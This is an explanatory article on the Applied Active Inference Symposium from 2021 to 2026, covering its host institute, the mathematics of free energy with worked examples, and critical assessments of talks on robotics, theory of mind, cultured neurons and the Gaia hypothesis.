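# The Applied Active Inference Symposium, 2021 to 2026

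## What the symposium is and how it began in 2021

The Applied Active Inference Symposium is a free online meeting about practical uses of active inference. Active inference is a theory in which an agent perceives, learns and acts using one model of what causes its observations. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, developed the theory. The Active Inference Institute, a small US nonprofit, has run the symposium every year since June 2021.

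The first edition, in 2021, was one long recorded conversation between Friston and a group of volunteers. The announcement of the *5th Applied Active Inference Symposium* (2025) listed livestreams, pre-recorded videos and interactive sessions over three days, and the Active Inference Institute's *June 2026 Newsletter* (2026) gave 12 and 13 November 2026 as the dates of a sixth. The Institute's *Call for Presentations and Workshops* (2025) was addressed to "researchers and practitioners", but the Institute is mainly a teaching organization, and its community includes students and self-taught people.

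### The host

The group behind the symposium is slightly older than the event. According to the Active Inference Institute's own history (2024), it began with a few people who met online in 2020 and called themselves Team Comm. They had already begun to livestream discussions of research papers when they published a paper on active inference in teams that September. In 2021 they started work as the Active Inference Lab, and that August the lab's *Quarterly Roundtable #3* (2021) described it as a "participatory online lab" that had just registered as a nonprofit in California.

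The Lab became the Active Inference Institute, a nonprofit in Delaware, in mid-2022. The Institute's *2022 Quarterly Roundtable #2* (2022), streamed on 29 June, still used the name "ActInfLab", but the newsletter had adopted the new name by December. The Institute was still seeking US tax-exempt status in August 2023, according to *The Active Inference Institute and Active Inference Ecosystem* (Aguirre, Boik and colleagues, 2023). The Internal Revenue Service recognized it as a 501(c)(3) charity in 2024, after a law firm had helped with the application for free.

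Volunteers do the Institute's work. Aguirre and colleagues described a "minimal budget with volunteer-only staff", and a year later the Institute still had no paid workers, though some donations covered part of its software bills. It releases its recorded streams, courses, papers and code for free under open licences. By 2026 it had a ten-member board and a scientific advisory board of 33, according to the Active Inference Institute's *January 2026 Newsletter* (2026).

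Friston, the theory's author, is one of the five legal founding members of the Institute, which hosts the symposium. The Institute openly hopes that "active inference" will become as common a term as "machine learning". That is some way off. Aguirre and colleagues found the phrase in 103 of about 1.77 million publications from 2022 in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers.

### How active inference works

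The Active Inference Institute explains active inference to newcomers by comparing it to the game of 20 Questions. One player thinks of an object, and the other asks about it, using each answer to revise their guess and choose the next question. Choosing the questions is the "active" part, and revising the guess is the "inference".

The mathematics begins with a generative model, an agent's probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world produce what it observes. If s is the hidden state and o is the observation, the generative model is the joint probability p(o,s). Friston's own work also began with generative models. *Five Fristonian Formulae* (Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2025) presents five of his equations in rough order of date, starting with simple generative models for statistics.

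Suppose a prize is equally likely to be on the left or on the right, and a cue points to the correct side 90% of the time. The generative model then has four entries. "Prize left, cue left" and "prize right, cue right" each have probability 0.45. "Prize left, cue right" and "prize right, cue left" each have probability 0.05.

When the cue points left, Bayes' rule says the agent should now be 90% sure of left. With four entries anyone can work that out by hand. In a realistic model the exact answer would mean summing over far too many hidden states, so the agent holds an approximate belief q(s) and improves it by lowering a quantity that it can compute, the variational free energy:

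F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)]

E_q means an average over the agent's beliefs, q(s). F can be rewritten as the surprise, −ln p(o), plus the gap between q(s) and the exact Bayesian answer. Surprise measures how improbable the observation was under the model. Because the gap is never negative, F is an upper bound on surprise, and an agent that lowers F by changing its beliefs narrows the gap.

In the example, the cue had an even chance of pointing left, so the surprise is ln 2, or 0.693 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). An agent that sees the cue but keeps its belief at 50–50 has a free energy (F) of 1.204 nats. If it changes its belief to 90% left, F falls to its minimum of 0.693 nats, and in this theory perception is that reduction in F.

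Action needs a second quantity, because when an agent is deciding what to do the observations haven't arrived yet. The agent scores each possible course of action by its expected free energy:

G = −(expected information gain) − (expected preference value)

Information gain is how much the agent expects an observation to reduce its uncertainty about the hidden state. Preference value is the average log probability of the outcomes under the agent's preferences, so outcomes it likes count as "probable". The agent favours actions with low G.

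The agent now chooses between two cues, one right 90% of the time and the other right half the time. Before it looks at either, its uncertainty about the prize is 0.693 nats. After the first cue, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats, so that cue provides 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats of information. The second provides none. If the agent prefers neither cue in itself, the first has the lower G and the agent consults it. An agent that preferred the sight of the second cue by more than 0.368 nats would consult that one instead.

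### The meeting of 21 June 2021

At the first symposium, the Lab's three working units, for education, communication and tools, each had a session of about 45 minutes with Friston. The moderator was Daniel Friedman, a co-founder then based in the entomology department at the University of California, Davis. Members had drafted the questions in weekly meetings. The edited transcript, which Friston, Douglass and colleagues (2021) published as *1st Applied Active Inference Symposium*, is entirely an interview. Nobody presented an experiment, and Friston described his answers as hand-waving twice during the communication session.

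Friedman opened with three themes that the Lab wanted to run through the day. The first was applying active inference to different kinds of system. The second was research debt, the burden that a badly explained framework puts on everyone who later has to learn it. The third was collective intelligence in teams, projects and whole communities.

The Lab's main remedy for research debt was a list of terms, which it had translated into five languages. It was also collecting citable definitions for each term. In the longer term, it planned to build an ontology, a formal dictionary that also states how the terms relate logically, so that someone could check whether a model had all the parts an active inference model needs. Friston advised choosing the core terms by starting from the generative model and letting the other ideas follow from it. He liked the ontology but wanted every term tied to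 the mathematics and traceable to information theory, linear algebra or differential equations. He said people enjoy the field's more poetic phrases, such as "epistemic affordance" (roughly, what you could learn from an action), but only some of them name anything fundamental.

He advised teaching with toy simulations. In his experience as a supervisor, a small working model shows students what the approach does and "can strip away the magic". He added that some of the most creative applications come from people who don't think much about how the approach works internally. If they get the generative model right, off-the-shelf software can usually do the rest.

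Friston was firmest about predictive coding, a scheme in which the brain predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct itself. Newcomers often mistake it for active inference. He objected that a statistician can do predictive coding just by minimizing variational free energy, and that this is "only half the game". In the prize example, predictive coding would raise the agent's confidence from 50% to 90% once the cue had pointed left. It would not help the agent decide which cue to look at, because that requires expected free energy, which scores events that haven't happened yet.

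He argued that reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximize reward, has the opposite gap, because it values states of the world but not finding things out. He granted that researchers in Bayesian reinforcement learning would say they already deal with this, but answered that they do it with a series of clever patches where a single objective would serve. The prize example partly supports those researchers. A reward-maximizer that tracks its own beliefs and plans two moves ahead will also consult the good cue, because following it raises the chance of the prize from 50% to 90%. Active inference adds a reason to consult the cue even when the agent plans no further than that step.

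#### Teams and online groups

The communication session opened with the question of how to demonstrate the theory without lecturing. Friston suggested using eye movements. Each time the eyes jump, a large signal crosses the retina, and the brain dampens it because the person caused it and can learn nothing from it. Visual illusions would also work, since they reveal what the brain assumes about the world, and a programmer can build a simulated agent that is subject to the same illusion.

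When asked how to win over neighbouring fields, he said the aim was to show how their theories fit together, never to replace them. But he said that getting attention would require showing that active inference beats plain deep learning by an order of magnitude. He thought this would be easy because he saw most machine learning benchmarks as inference problems. He did not name a benchmark or a result, and nothing else in the meeting supports the claim.

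Friston also applied the generative model to online communication. Two people understand each other most efficiently when they share one, he said, so much of communicating is working out whether the other person is "like me". He then passed on an idea he had heard, that a population can only split stably into an in-group and an out-group of equal size, because any smaller group eventually gets absorbed. He gave Trump against Biden and the Brexit vote as examples, and said someone ought to simulate it. Two close votes are weak evidence, and parties competing for the same voters in the middle would also end up with about half each, whatever their supporters' generative models looked like.

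He had a more developed answer about teams that won't work together. A team that keeps to itself, he suggested, resembles a patient with agoraphobia. Both hold very precise beliefs about where they belong and whom they should talk to, and given those beliefs it makes sense to withdraw. Psychotherapy loosens such beliefs by letting the patient try out other ways of behaving in a safe place, and the usual methods for getting teams to cooperate probably do the same. Active inference itself would contribute only a shared story about what was going on. (He finished by prescribing a retreat and "lots of magic mushrooms", which Friedman summed up as drugs for teams.)

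Friedman also asked whether one can treat a team or a community as an active inference agent. Friston first argued optimistically from physics that if the levels really nest, some patterns of behaviour must repeat at each of them, so what works in talking to your children should work for a president addressing a country. He then took much of this back, because the physics he had in mind mostly assumes identical particles, which people aren't. He didn't think formal answers existed yet, and expected them to come from simulations in which every member of the group is an active inference agent.

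In response to a later question from Lab member Stephen Sillett, Friston said that two systems synchronize only if each can affect the other, so a one-way streamed concert will feel like television. The audience needs a way to change what the performers do.

#### Software

In the tools session, Friston told the Lab that it had few choices to make. One can draw any generative model as a factor graph, a diagram of which quantities depend directly on which, and a computer can then do inference by passing messages along the links. The appropriate family of message-passing schemes depends on whether the quantities are continuous, like those robots deal with, or discrete, like those in language. He recommended ForneyLab, a toolbox from the engineer Bert de Vries's group. His own group used MATLAB because its code looks like the equations in a linear algebra textbook. He wished for a graphical program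 in which a user could compose a generative model and the world the agent will face, then click run.

According to Friston and colleagues, he called inference and learning solved problems but structure learning an open one. Structure learning means finding the right generative model, that is, working out how many hidden factors it has and which of them interact. Researchers can compare candidate models proposed by experts, or start with an overly complex model and prune it, but he saw no clear answer. This matters because his advice all day had been to get the generative model right and let everything else follow.

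He also speculated that future robots might develop in stages, first learning to control their own attention, then inferring their own mood from evidence such as a falling battery, and finally telling themselves apart from others like them. The Lab's nearer goal was to enter an agent in the NetHack Challenge, a contest to play a dungeon game drawn in text characters. Friedman hoped that curiosity might achieve there what others were attempting with a network of three billion parameters. The contest was the closest thing to a direct test against deep learning that the meeting discussed. The Lab was still recruiting for it in August, with a deadline of 15 October.

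The last question was about modelling pandemics and other large social problems, of which Friston had recent experience from Covid-19. He gave what he called a "somewhat deflationary" answer, saying that this takes only ordinary good science and the right generative model, not the "high church" of the free energy principle. The difficulty is in the dull details. Daily case counts, for instance, depend on who gets tested and why, so the model has to include testing policy as well as the virus. Adding another source of data, such as a second measure of people's movements, might add half an hour to the wait for each result, and the modeller has to judge whether the information is worth the wait.

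### The free energy principle and the testability objection

Active inference is based on the free energy principle, Friston's broader claim that any system that stays distinct from its surroundings can be described as minimizing variational free energy. The system stays distinct because it has a Markov blanket, the set of states through which it and its surroundings affect each other. For an animal, these are roughly its senses and muscles. The blanket separates the system from its surroundings statistically, which means that someone who knew the blanket's exact state would learn nothing more about the outside by examining the inside.

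At the 2021 meeting, Friston presented the principle as a relative of the least-action principles in physics, which identify the path a system will most probably take. He said it differs from them in requiring a careful distinction between the system and the rest of the world. When Sillett asked about competing interpretations of Markov blankets, which define that boundary, Friston replied that only one could be correct and that researchers were still working out how to derive it from a system's equations of motion.

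The standard objection is that all this is too general to test. Cells, people and thermostats all stay distinct from their surroundings, and if the description fits everything that lasts, no observation could count against it. Wolfgang Stegemann made this objection in a reader's comment under the philosophy blog Brains' *AI and Agency* interview with Friston. Stegemann argued that anyone can reinterpret any behaviour after the fact as free energy minimization, and that the central claim is circular: organisms survive because they minimize free energy, and the principle defines minimizing free energy in terms of survival.

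Friston had accepted the premise years before. In the transcript from Friston and colleagues, he says the principle is "neither right or wrong" and likens it to Hamilton's principle in mechanics. Testing starts when somebody applies the principle to a particular person or population, because they then have to choose a specific generative model. They may well choose the wrong one, and data can show that another fits better. Stegemann knows this reply and considers it a deflection that shields the theory from scrutiny.

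The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it means that an animal's choices can't test the free energy principle. If an animal faces the two cues and ignores the good one, a researcher could conclude that it thinks the cue is unreliable, or that it dislikes looking at it. Both explanations fit the behaviour and are consistent with the principle. A researcher can still test a specific model by writing it down beforehand, including the assumed reliability of the cue and the animal's preferences, and then comparing it with rivals on the same data. Variational free energy helps with this comparison because it penalizes needless complexity. If the model wins, the result supports that model but not the free energy principle, because a loss would not have counted against the principle. To show that active inference was worth using, at least one of the rivals has to come from outside the theory,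 such as an ordinary reinforcement learner.

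## Robotics: the 2022 symposium

The Active Inference Institute's *2nd Applied Active Inference Symposium* (2022) had nine talks on 31 July 2022, in two livestreams of about four hours each. Both livestreams ended in a roundtable, and Friston joined the second roundtable. This was the first edition built from research talks. One talk drew on a comparison between a simulated robot arm running active inference and an ordinary reinforcement learner. Friston, Schneider and colleagues (2022) published the proceedings under the title "Robotics".

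That March, Friston and another speaker, Noor Sajid, had co-written an outlook for the field, *How Active Inference Could Help Revolutionise Robotics*, with Da Costa, Lanillos and others (2022). They hoped for robots that adapt when conditions change and ask a person for help when unsure. They conceded that nobody had yet scaled active inference to problems as large as those that deep reinforcement learning handles. In simple environments, they wrote, active inference generally did at least as well as established methods, and better in volatile or ambiguous ones.

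### Schneider's tilted table

Tim Schneider, of the Technical University of Darmstadt, worked on a task in which reward is very hard to find. In *Active Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, Schneider, Belousov and colleagues (2022) simulated a robot arm that has to push a ball up a tilted table into a target zone while balancing it on its fingertip. The attempt fails if the ball rolls off. The agent earns reward only inside the zone and doesn't know where the zone is, so until it first reaches the zone it can learn only how the ball moves. A harder version has holes in the table that trap the ball.

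The agent learns to predict the ball's movement and the reward with a group of neural networks. Before each move it imagines many sequences of actions and chooses the one with the highest score:

score = expected reward + expected information gain

This is expected free energy with the sign reversed. Schneider and colleagues define the agent's preferences so that an outcome with reward r has probability proportional to e^r. The log of that probability is r plus a constant, so the preference value becomes the expected reward.

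The information gain here is about the networks' weights, which represent how the ball behaves. The agent estimates it from how much the networks disagree. If they all predict that the ball will roll left, watching it roll left teaches the agent almost nothing, but if their predictions differ, the result will rule some of them out. With five equally trusted networks, an observation that singled out one of them would provide ln 5, about 1.6 nats. The calculation takes so much computing that the agent can make only four decisions a second.

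On the plain table, the agent learned to bring the ball to the target. The same agent without the information term never found the target in 10,000 attempts, and neither did soft actor-critic, a popular reinforcement learning method that explores by keeping its actions varied. On the table with holes, only the full agent found the target within 30,000 attempts. The version without the information term left the upper half of that table unexplored.

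After the symposium, *Active Exploration for Robotic Manipulation* (Schneider, Belousov and colleagues, 2022) added a real arm and two more reinforcement learning baselines, both of which learn a model of their environment. All three baselines failed in simulation, and the team did not run them on the real arm. The real arm learned the plain task from scratch in about 21 hours. After 5,000 steps it had not found the target, but it could balance the ball and was exploring the table systematically. By 30,000 steps it had found the reward and was pursuing it, and by 150,000 it could repeatedly hold the ball at the target.

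Motion capture tracked the real ball's position but not its spin, so the agent couldn't tell whether the ball was sliding or rolling, and jittery movements made the ball unpredictable. To address this, the team had the networks also learn how uncertain each prediction was, which led the planner to avoid jitter. But when the networks learned this too early in training, the agent became so pessimistic that it stopped moving, so the team added uncertainty learning only after 60,000 steps.

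This is good evidence that seeking information helps when reward is rare, because the agent failed once the researchers removed that one term. It is much weaker evidence for active inference over reinforcement learning in general. Schneider and colleagues knew of no established benchmark, so they designed their own tasks to be hard to explore. They also left out reinforcement learning methods that add a bonus for curiosity, because they didn't consider those methods purely model-based. Those methods would have been the most informative comparison, since they also seek out the unfamiliar.

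Whether the agent is an active inference agent is also debatable. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023), which reviews several such designs, calls the method a great contribution to reinforcement learning for robots but not "a complete deep active inference agent". An active inference agent usually infers the state of the world from its observations, whereas this one receives the positions and velocities directly. Schneider and colleagues present the method as model-based reinforcement learning that draws on active inference, but add that it can still be read as active inference if the unknown network weights count as the hidden state.

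### Verbelen's world models from pixels

Tim Verbelen's robots start with much less, and have to learn which patterns matter in the thousands of pixel values from a camera. His group at Ghent University had already published a version of the method in *Deep Active Inference for Autonomous Robot Navigation* (Çatal, Wauthier and colleagues, 2020). They drove a wheeled robot up and down the aisles of a warehouse lab for two hours, recorded the camera images and the robot's motion, and used the recordings to train three neural networks together.

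One network predicts the robot's next hidden state from its last state and action. Another estimates that state with the help of the new camera image. The remaining network tries to redraw the image from the estimated state. The state itself is a list of 128 numbers, each with its own uncertainty, and nobody decides beforehand what they stand for. Training lowers the variational free energy, which here comes to

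F = error in the redrawn image + gap between the predicted and estimated states

The first term forces the state to contain whatever the robot needs to reproduce the view. The second makes the state predictable from what came before. Once both are low, the robot can predict a series of future states without the camera and generate images of the views it expects.

To choose an action, the robot simulates driving straight, turning left and turning right, for up to 55 steps ahead (about 11 seconds). It computes an expected free energy for each path, which falls as the predicted states get closer to the preferred ones and as the predicted views get less ambiguous. It then carries out the first action of the path with the lowest value and plans again. Çatal and colleagues set the preferred states by demonstration, using those the model recorded while the robot drove down the middle of an aisle.

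From random starting positions, the robot turned, drove along the middle of the aisle to the end, and turned around. It recovered when someone pushed it. But Çatal and colleagues did not report a success rate or compare the robot with another controller, and a much simpler program that measured the distance to the shelves might have done the same job. The advance was that the robot learned the possible states in its generative model from real images, whereas in most earlier work the designer had listed them by hand. It remained an open question how to choose preferences for harder tasks and which actions to consider.

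### Cloutier's Lego robots

Jean-François Cloutier, a software developer, used the vocabulary of active inference without its equations. His robots instead run many small programs at once, which exchange messages. The idea comes from *The Society of Mind* by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who proposed that intelligence could emerge from many simple processes. The robots are small Lego rovers that look for "food" (coloured paper in front of an infrared beacon) and avoid obstacles.

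*Towards a symbolic implementation of Active Inference for Lego robots* (Cloutier, 2022) describes four versions of the system. Cloutier started the first in 2017, before hearing of active inference, and it learned nothing. Its programs produced so many messages that the Lego processor fell behind, and the robot had to sleep for a few seconds to catch up. The second version followed in 2018, after Cloutier read a book by the philosopher Andy Clark on the predictive brain. This version got better at choosing actions with practice, but Cloutier came to think its design was muddled.

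In the third version, every program is what Cloutier calls a generative model. Each one holds beliefs, such as whether food is near, and works in short timed rounds. It first sends the programs below it predictions of what they believe, while the lowest programs predict sensor readings. A lower program whose beliefs differ from the prediction sends back a prediction error. If no error arrives, the prediction stands. At the end of the round, the program updates its beliefs by rules that Cloutier wrote, then picks a sequence of actions that has worked before. Occasionally it tries a different sequence to avoid getting stuck.

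These robots can also react to each other. A robot that sees another moving in a straight line infers that the other has found food, and may follow it. If the other robot is moving chaotically, the observer infers panic and believes that it is in danger too. Cloutier had to add a safeguard to stop the robots from triggering each other indefinitely.

Cloutier argues that the third version conforms "quite well" with the ontology of active inference, because the robot uses generative models for all prediction, belief updating and action selection. Cloutier therefore calls it a symbolic implementation of active inference, but an incomplete one, since the robot learns only which actions work and never revises the models. Under Cloutier's stricter standard, a robot conforms to active inference if an analysis of data from its runs finds that it minimizes free energy. In 2022 Cloutier had not worked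 out how to do that analysis.

Under the mathematical definition, the third version does not count as active inference. Active inference can handle symbols, since it has a standard form for discrete states, but that form assigns a probability to each state. Without those probabilities, the robot has no variational free energy to lower and no expected free energy with which to compare actions. It also explores by occasionally trying something else, which is closer to the undirected exploration that failed on Schneider's table than to a search for information. Cloutier's stricter standard could settle the matter, as long as the analyst writes down the generative model before seeing the runs.

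Some roboticists would object to using symbols. Bruno Lara, who spoke at the same meeting about the dynamics of prediction errors, belongs to a tradition that bases cognition on the body's sensing and movement. Ciria and Lara (2026), in *Cognitive Robotics Review*, contrast this with "abstract symbolic processing". Cloutier's fourth version partly meets the objection, because the robot is supposed to work out most of its symbols from its own experience.

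That version, described in *Symbolic Cognitive Robotics* (Cloutier, 2024), is far more ambitious. The robot starts with little more than programs for its sensors and motors and creates the rest itself. Each new program looks for logical rules that explain what it has observed, and supervising programs add programs to the society or remove them. Prediction errors now carry a precision from 0 to 100%, and when several conflict, the most precise one takes precedence. The robot can also act just to test a belief, which brings the design closer to active inference than the third version was. It has feelings of a sort, including hunger, pain and boredom, and it "dies" if it runs out of energy.

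Cloutier was still building this robot in 2026. In January, Cloutier told the Active Inference Institute that the "experience" step of each program's cycle was complete and work on the "feel" step had begun. By the Institute's *April 2026 Newsletter* (2026), Cloutier had finished a first pass through perception and moved on to action. In June, Cloutier told the Institute that action had turned out to be "surprisingly complex" because programs with competing priorities have to agree on a plan. After many revisions, Cloutier had a design and was coding it. The public code, *Karma Agency*, had 314 recorded changes and a notice that it was under construction. Cloutier's updates that year described no trial of the finished robot and no free energy analysis.

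Cloutier has been a regular at the symposium. The Active Inference Institute's *July 2023 Newsletter* (2023) listed Cloutier among that year's speakers, as did the announcement of the *5th Applied Active Inference Symposium* in 2025.

### The other talks

Wen-Hua Chen gave a talk on robots that search autonomously, approaching exploration from control engineering. In dual control, an action both steers a system and provides information about it. A robot looking for a gas leak, for example, might take a detour to get a better reading. Expected free energy involves a similar trade-off, so dual control is one of the established methods that active inference has to outperform.

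Sajid spoke about agents that learn their preferences, which relates to the question Çatal and colleagues had left open. Matt Brown spoke about real-time control through homeostatic feedback, in which a robot acts to keep internal quantities, such as its charge, within bounds. The hunger in Cloutier's later robots is based on the same idea.

Adam Safron spoke about mapping and navigation. Roboticists call building a map while working out one's own place on it "simultaneous localization and mapping". Safron proposed a generalized version as a common framework for natural and artificial intelligence, with the brain's hippocampal system as the model to reverse engineer. He had already worked with Verbelen's group, and *Spatial and Temporal Hierarchy for Autonomous Navigation using Active Inference* (2023) cites their joint 2021 paper on robot navigation. Ben White's talk, on artificial empathy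 and collective intelligence, was the furthest from robot hardware and anticipated the theme of the next symposium.

### Robot experiments in 2025 and 2026

The 2022 robots had trouble planning quickly and far ahead. Schneider and colleagues had suggested dividing the work between a slow planner and a fast controller for balance. Two projects from late 2025 also divide the work by speed, but inside the world model. *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (2025) uses a model with several levels, in which the slower levels can follow the course of a task while the faster ones track moment-to-moment changes. *Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model* (2025) applies a similar model to exploration and navigation in real surroundings. In place of fixed manoeuvres like the warehouse robot's three, it uses a diffusion policy, a neural network that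 gradually turns random noise into plausible actions.

*Distributional Active Inference* (2026), citing studies from 2018 to 2021, reports that active inference agents can solve standard reinforcement learning benchmarks, often performing comparably to classical algorithms. Comparable performance is well short of the order-of-magnitude advantage that Friston thought in 2021 would be easy to show. The paper also notes that most practical active inference agents still depend on a learned world model and often on explicit planning. This takes time at every decision, whereas many reinforcement learners do most of their computation in training and then map each observation to an action.

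In the talk abstract *Active Inference for Adaptive Robots*, Verbelen (2025), who has since moved to the AI company VERSES, argues that the usual methods often need vast amounts of data for each task and cope badly with unforeseen situations. Schneider's experiments can't show how much data active inference would save, because the baselines never solved the task. A fair test would give both kinds of robot a task they can learn, count the hours each one takes, and then introduce a change that neither has encountered before.

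*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) makes an engineering argument for active inference but reports no experiment. Conventional robots often have separate modules for perception, control and learning, each with its own objective, and engineers have to build the interfaces between them. Active inference would replace these with one objective. According to the paper, conventional designs work well in stable, narrowly defined settings, but active inference should do better where conditions fluctuate. The paper's most testable claim is that a robot that runs inference by passing messages within its model can stop at any moment and act on its current beliefs. Under a hard time limit, the robot would still have an answer, though a less accurate one. An engineer could test this on a task like Schneider's by shortening the time allowed for each decision and recording how often the ball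 falls.

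## Collective intelligence and society: the 2023 and 2024 symposia

The third symposium, "Enacting Ecosystems of Shared Intelligence", moved from robots to groups. The Institute streamed it on 22 August 2023 in two parts, at 2:00 and 14:30 UTC, so people in most time zones could watch one of them at a reasonable hour. The Active Inference Institute's *May 2023 Newsletter* (2023) had announced talks, workshops and roundtables. The first livestream had sessions with Nynke Boiten, Takuya Isomura and Inês Hipólito on pairs of players, networks of neurons and the planet. The Institute's July newsletter also listed Friston, Cloutier, the engineer Bert de Vries and the researcher Mahault Albarracin, who presumably spoke in the second.

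The fourth edition ran from 13 to 15 November 2024 and was the first to last three days. The Active Inference Institute (2024) announced more than 25 presenters and named bioregional modelling as a key focus. A bioregion is an area defined by its ecology, such as a watershed, rather than by political borders. The abstract book, which Kiefer, Tolchinsky and colleagues (2024) published the day before the meeting, lists 30 contributors.

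### Boiten and the game of matching pennies

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe and want. Boiten reviewed the existing active inference accounts of it and proposed a model of a player in matching pennies, one of the simplest games in which theory of mind matters. Two players, Ann and Ben, each show one side of a penny at the same time. Ann wins a penny from Ben if the sides match, and Ben wins one from her if they differ.

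A player who chooses at random breaks even on average, whatever the other does. To do better, Ann has to predict Ben. If she is 70% sure that he will show tails, she can expect to win 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 pennies a round by showing tails. In an active inference model of Ann, the hidden state is whatever drives Ben's choices, his past moves are her observations, and winning is the outcome she prefers.

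Suppose both players have just shown heads, so Ben lost. A simple rule for Ben is to repeat a choice that won and switch after one that lost. Ann can beat this rule once she has noticed it. But if Ben works out what Ann now believes about him, he can beat her in turn, and so on:

| Depth of reasoning | Player | Expects the other to show | Shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ben | (no expectation) | tails |
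| 1 | Ann | tails | tails |
| 2 | Ben | tails | heads |
| 3 | Ann | heads | heads |
| 4 | Ben | heads | tails |

At depth 4, Ben is back to the move he would have made without thinking about Ann. Deeper reasoning therefore isn't always better. If Ann reasons to depth 3 and Ben is following his rule, she shows heads against his tails and loses. She needs to be one step ahead of him, so she also has to estimate how deeply he reasons.

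The modeller has to end this regress, because nothing in the game does. Manenti, Khoneiveh and Gläscher (2025), in *A new multi-level Theory of Mind model for strategic decision-making scenarios*, note that existing models typically put a fixed rule at the lowest level, such as the one Ben started with. In their model, the lowest level is a belief spread over several possible strategies, and this belief changes as the game goes on. In simulated games, the model correctly identified the strategies that had produced the moves.

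Boiten offered ideas for building in these recursive beliefs but presented no results. Such a model can be tested, because different depths of recursion predict different moves. *Estimating the Use of Higher-Order Theory of Mind Using Computational Agents* describes how to do this by building an artificial player for each depth and using Bayesian model selection to find which one best matches the choices of real children and adults.

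Active inference researchers have since applied theory of mind to cooperation as well. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Catal and colleagues (2025) give each agent separate models of its own beliefs and of the other agents' beliefs, which it uses to plan. Friston had argued in 2021 that two people understand each other most efficiently when they share a generative model. These agents can cooperate without sharing a model of the task or sending each other messages.

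### Isomura's neurons

Isomura had the strongest evidence of either meeting. Two weeks before the symposium, Isomura, Kotani and colleagues, including Friston, had reported a test on living neurons in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (2023). They grew cortical cells from rat embryos in dishes with 64 electrodes and delivered small electrical pulses through 32 of them.

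Two hidden sources, each on or off at random, determined the pulses. Half of the 32 electrodes followed the first source with 75% probability and the second with 25%. The other half had these probabilities reversed. The cells received only the mixture. The team ran 100 sessions, each with the same sequence of 256 patterns, delivered one a second and followed by about four minutes of rest. By the end, many of the recorded neurons responded mainly to one source or the other.

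To get a prediction out of the free energy principle, the team first needed the network's generative model, and they worked backwards to find it. They started from a standard equation for neural activity:

rate of change of x ∝ −ln[x / (1 − x)] + W·o + h

Here x is the activity, o the pattern of pulses, W the strengths of the connections and h the firing threshold. Integrating the negative of the right-hand side gives a quantity that the activity lowers over time. Isomura and Friston had shown earlier that this quantity has the same form as variational free energy for a simple generative model. Each part of the network then has a Bayesian counterpart. The activity corresponds to a belief about which sources are on, and the connections correspond to a belief about how the sources produce the pulses. The threshold corresponds to the prior, which is how likely a source is to be on before any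 pulse arrives.

If the connections also change to lower free energy, the starting values determine how the network will learn. The team estimated those values from the first 10 sessions and then predicted sessions 11 to 100 without looking at the later data. In 30 experiments, the error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4% up to session 100, where the team could predict more than 80% of the neurons' responses.

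They also tested the claim about thresholds. In a simulation, changing the prior from 0.5 to either 0.2 or 0.8 badly disrupted learning. If the claim is right, drugs that make real neurons less or more excitable should also disrupt learning, and both kinds did. This test is less impressive than the first, since most theories of learning would predict that sedated or overexcited cells learn badly.

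Isomura and colleagues addressed the criticism that the free energy principle can describe any data. They agreed that matching a network to a Bayesian model would prove little by itself, and said this was why they had predicted data they hadn't used. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a later review, calls the result the most direct evidence yet that such networks perform variational Bayesian inference.

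The experiment supports a specific model of how these neurons learn. The same activity equation and learning rule would give the same predictions without any reference to free energy. The team argued that simpler learning rules can't separate the sources, but the published results don't compare their rule with a rival on the same recordings. The pulses were also the same in every session, so the prediction was about how responses to a familiar sequence would develop. The cells couldn't change the input they received, so the experiment tested perception and learning but not the choice of actions, which is where active inference differs most from its competitors.

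In a symposium talk on "shared intelligence", Isomura proposed a possible extension of the method from neurons to social animals, using the example of songbirds that communicate with several others of their species. Unlike a dish of cells, a singing bird changes what it hears, so a researcher would have to model several learners that keep altering each other's observations.

### Hipólito and the Gaia hypothesis

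Hipólito spoke about a much larger system, the biosphere. In the 1970s, James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis developed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that life on Earth keeps the planet fit for life. The Sun has brightened by at least 30% since life began, yet temperatures have stayed within the range that life needs. *Resurrecting Gaia* (Montgomery and Hipólito, 2023), the paper the talk was based on, applies the free energy principle to the biosphere.

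They draw a Markov blanket around it. The inside is the living and geological processes of the biosphere, and the outside is everything else, from the molten core to the Sun. The outside affects the inside through influences such as sunlight, tides and meteor impacts. They list the Earth's gravity, its magnetic field and the radiation it emits as the ways the inside affects the outside. These are odd choices for the planet's actions, because life has no obvious control over any of them except part of the radiation. They also describe an earlier model of the climate alone, which has more plausible actions, namely changes in the greenhouse effect and in how much sunlight the Earth reflects.

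Montgomery and Hipólito then argue that a living thing that learns of a threat to its survival should act to remove it, and that humanity knows about climate change but has done far too little. They conclude that humanity is ill with "biophilia deficiency syndrome" (biophilia is an inborn affinity for other living things), which they compare to Parkinson's disease. On their account, patients with Parkinson's struggle to start moving because they can't ignore the evidence from their own bodies that they aren't moving. Similarly, a society that keeps noticing its own inaction may go on doing nothing. Their remedies include climate commitments by governments and an education that connects pupils with local ecosystems.

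Under this argument, humanity's behavior can't count as evidence against the free energy principle. If humanity had acted, that would have confirmed the principle, and its failure to act counts as sickness. People could also propose the same remedies without using the concept of a Markov blanket.

### Does it help to call a group an agent?

The Gaia talk raises a wider problem for a symposium about shared intelligence. In its 2024 overview, the Active Inference Institute says that active inference treats "all systems - from elementary particles to planetary ecosystems - as agents". If so, calling a team or a planet an agent may only describe it in new terms, without explaining it.

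The word may add little to Lovelock's own illustration, the simulated planet Daisyworld. When the planet is cold, black daisies spread because they absorb sunlight and warm up, and this warms the planet. When the Sun brightens, white daisies, which reflect sunlight, take over and cool it. The temperature stays near what suits daisies. Montgomery and Hipólito themselves cite later work showing that competition between the daisies can explain this without a higher principle, at least on some timescales.

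They reply that Gaia is a perspective rather than a factual claim, and should be judged by its usefulness. When you meet someone in the street, you treat them as one person, although you could also describe them as 40 trillion microorganisms living together. Neither description is false, but the first is usually more useful.

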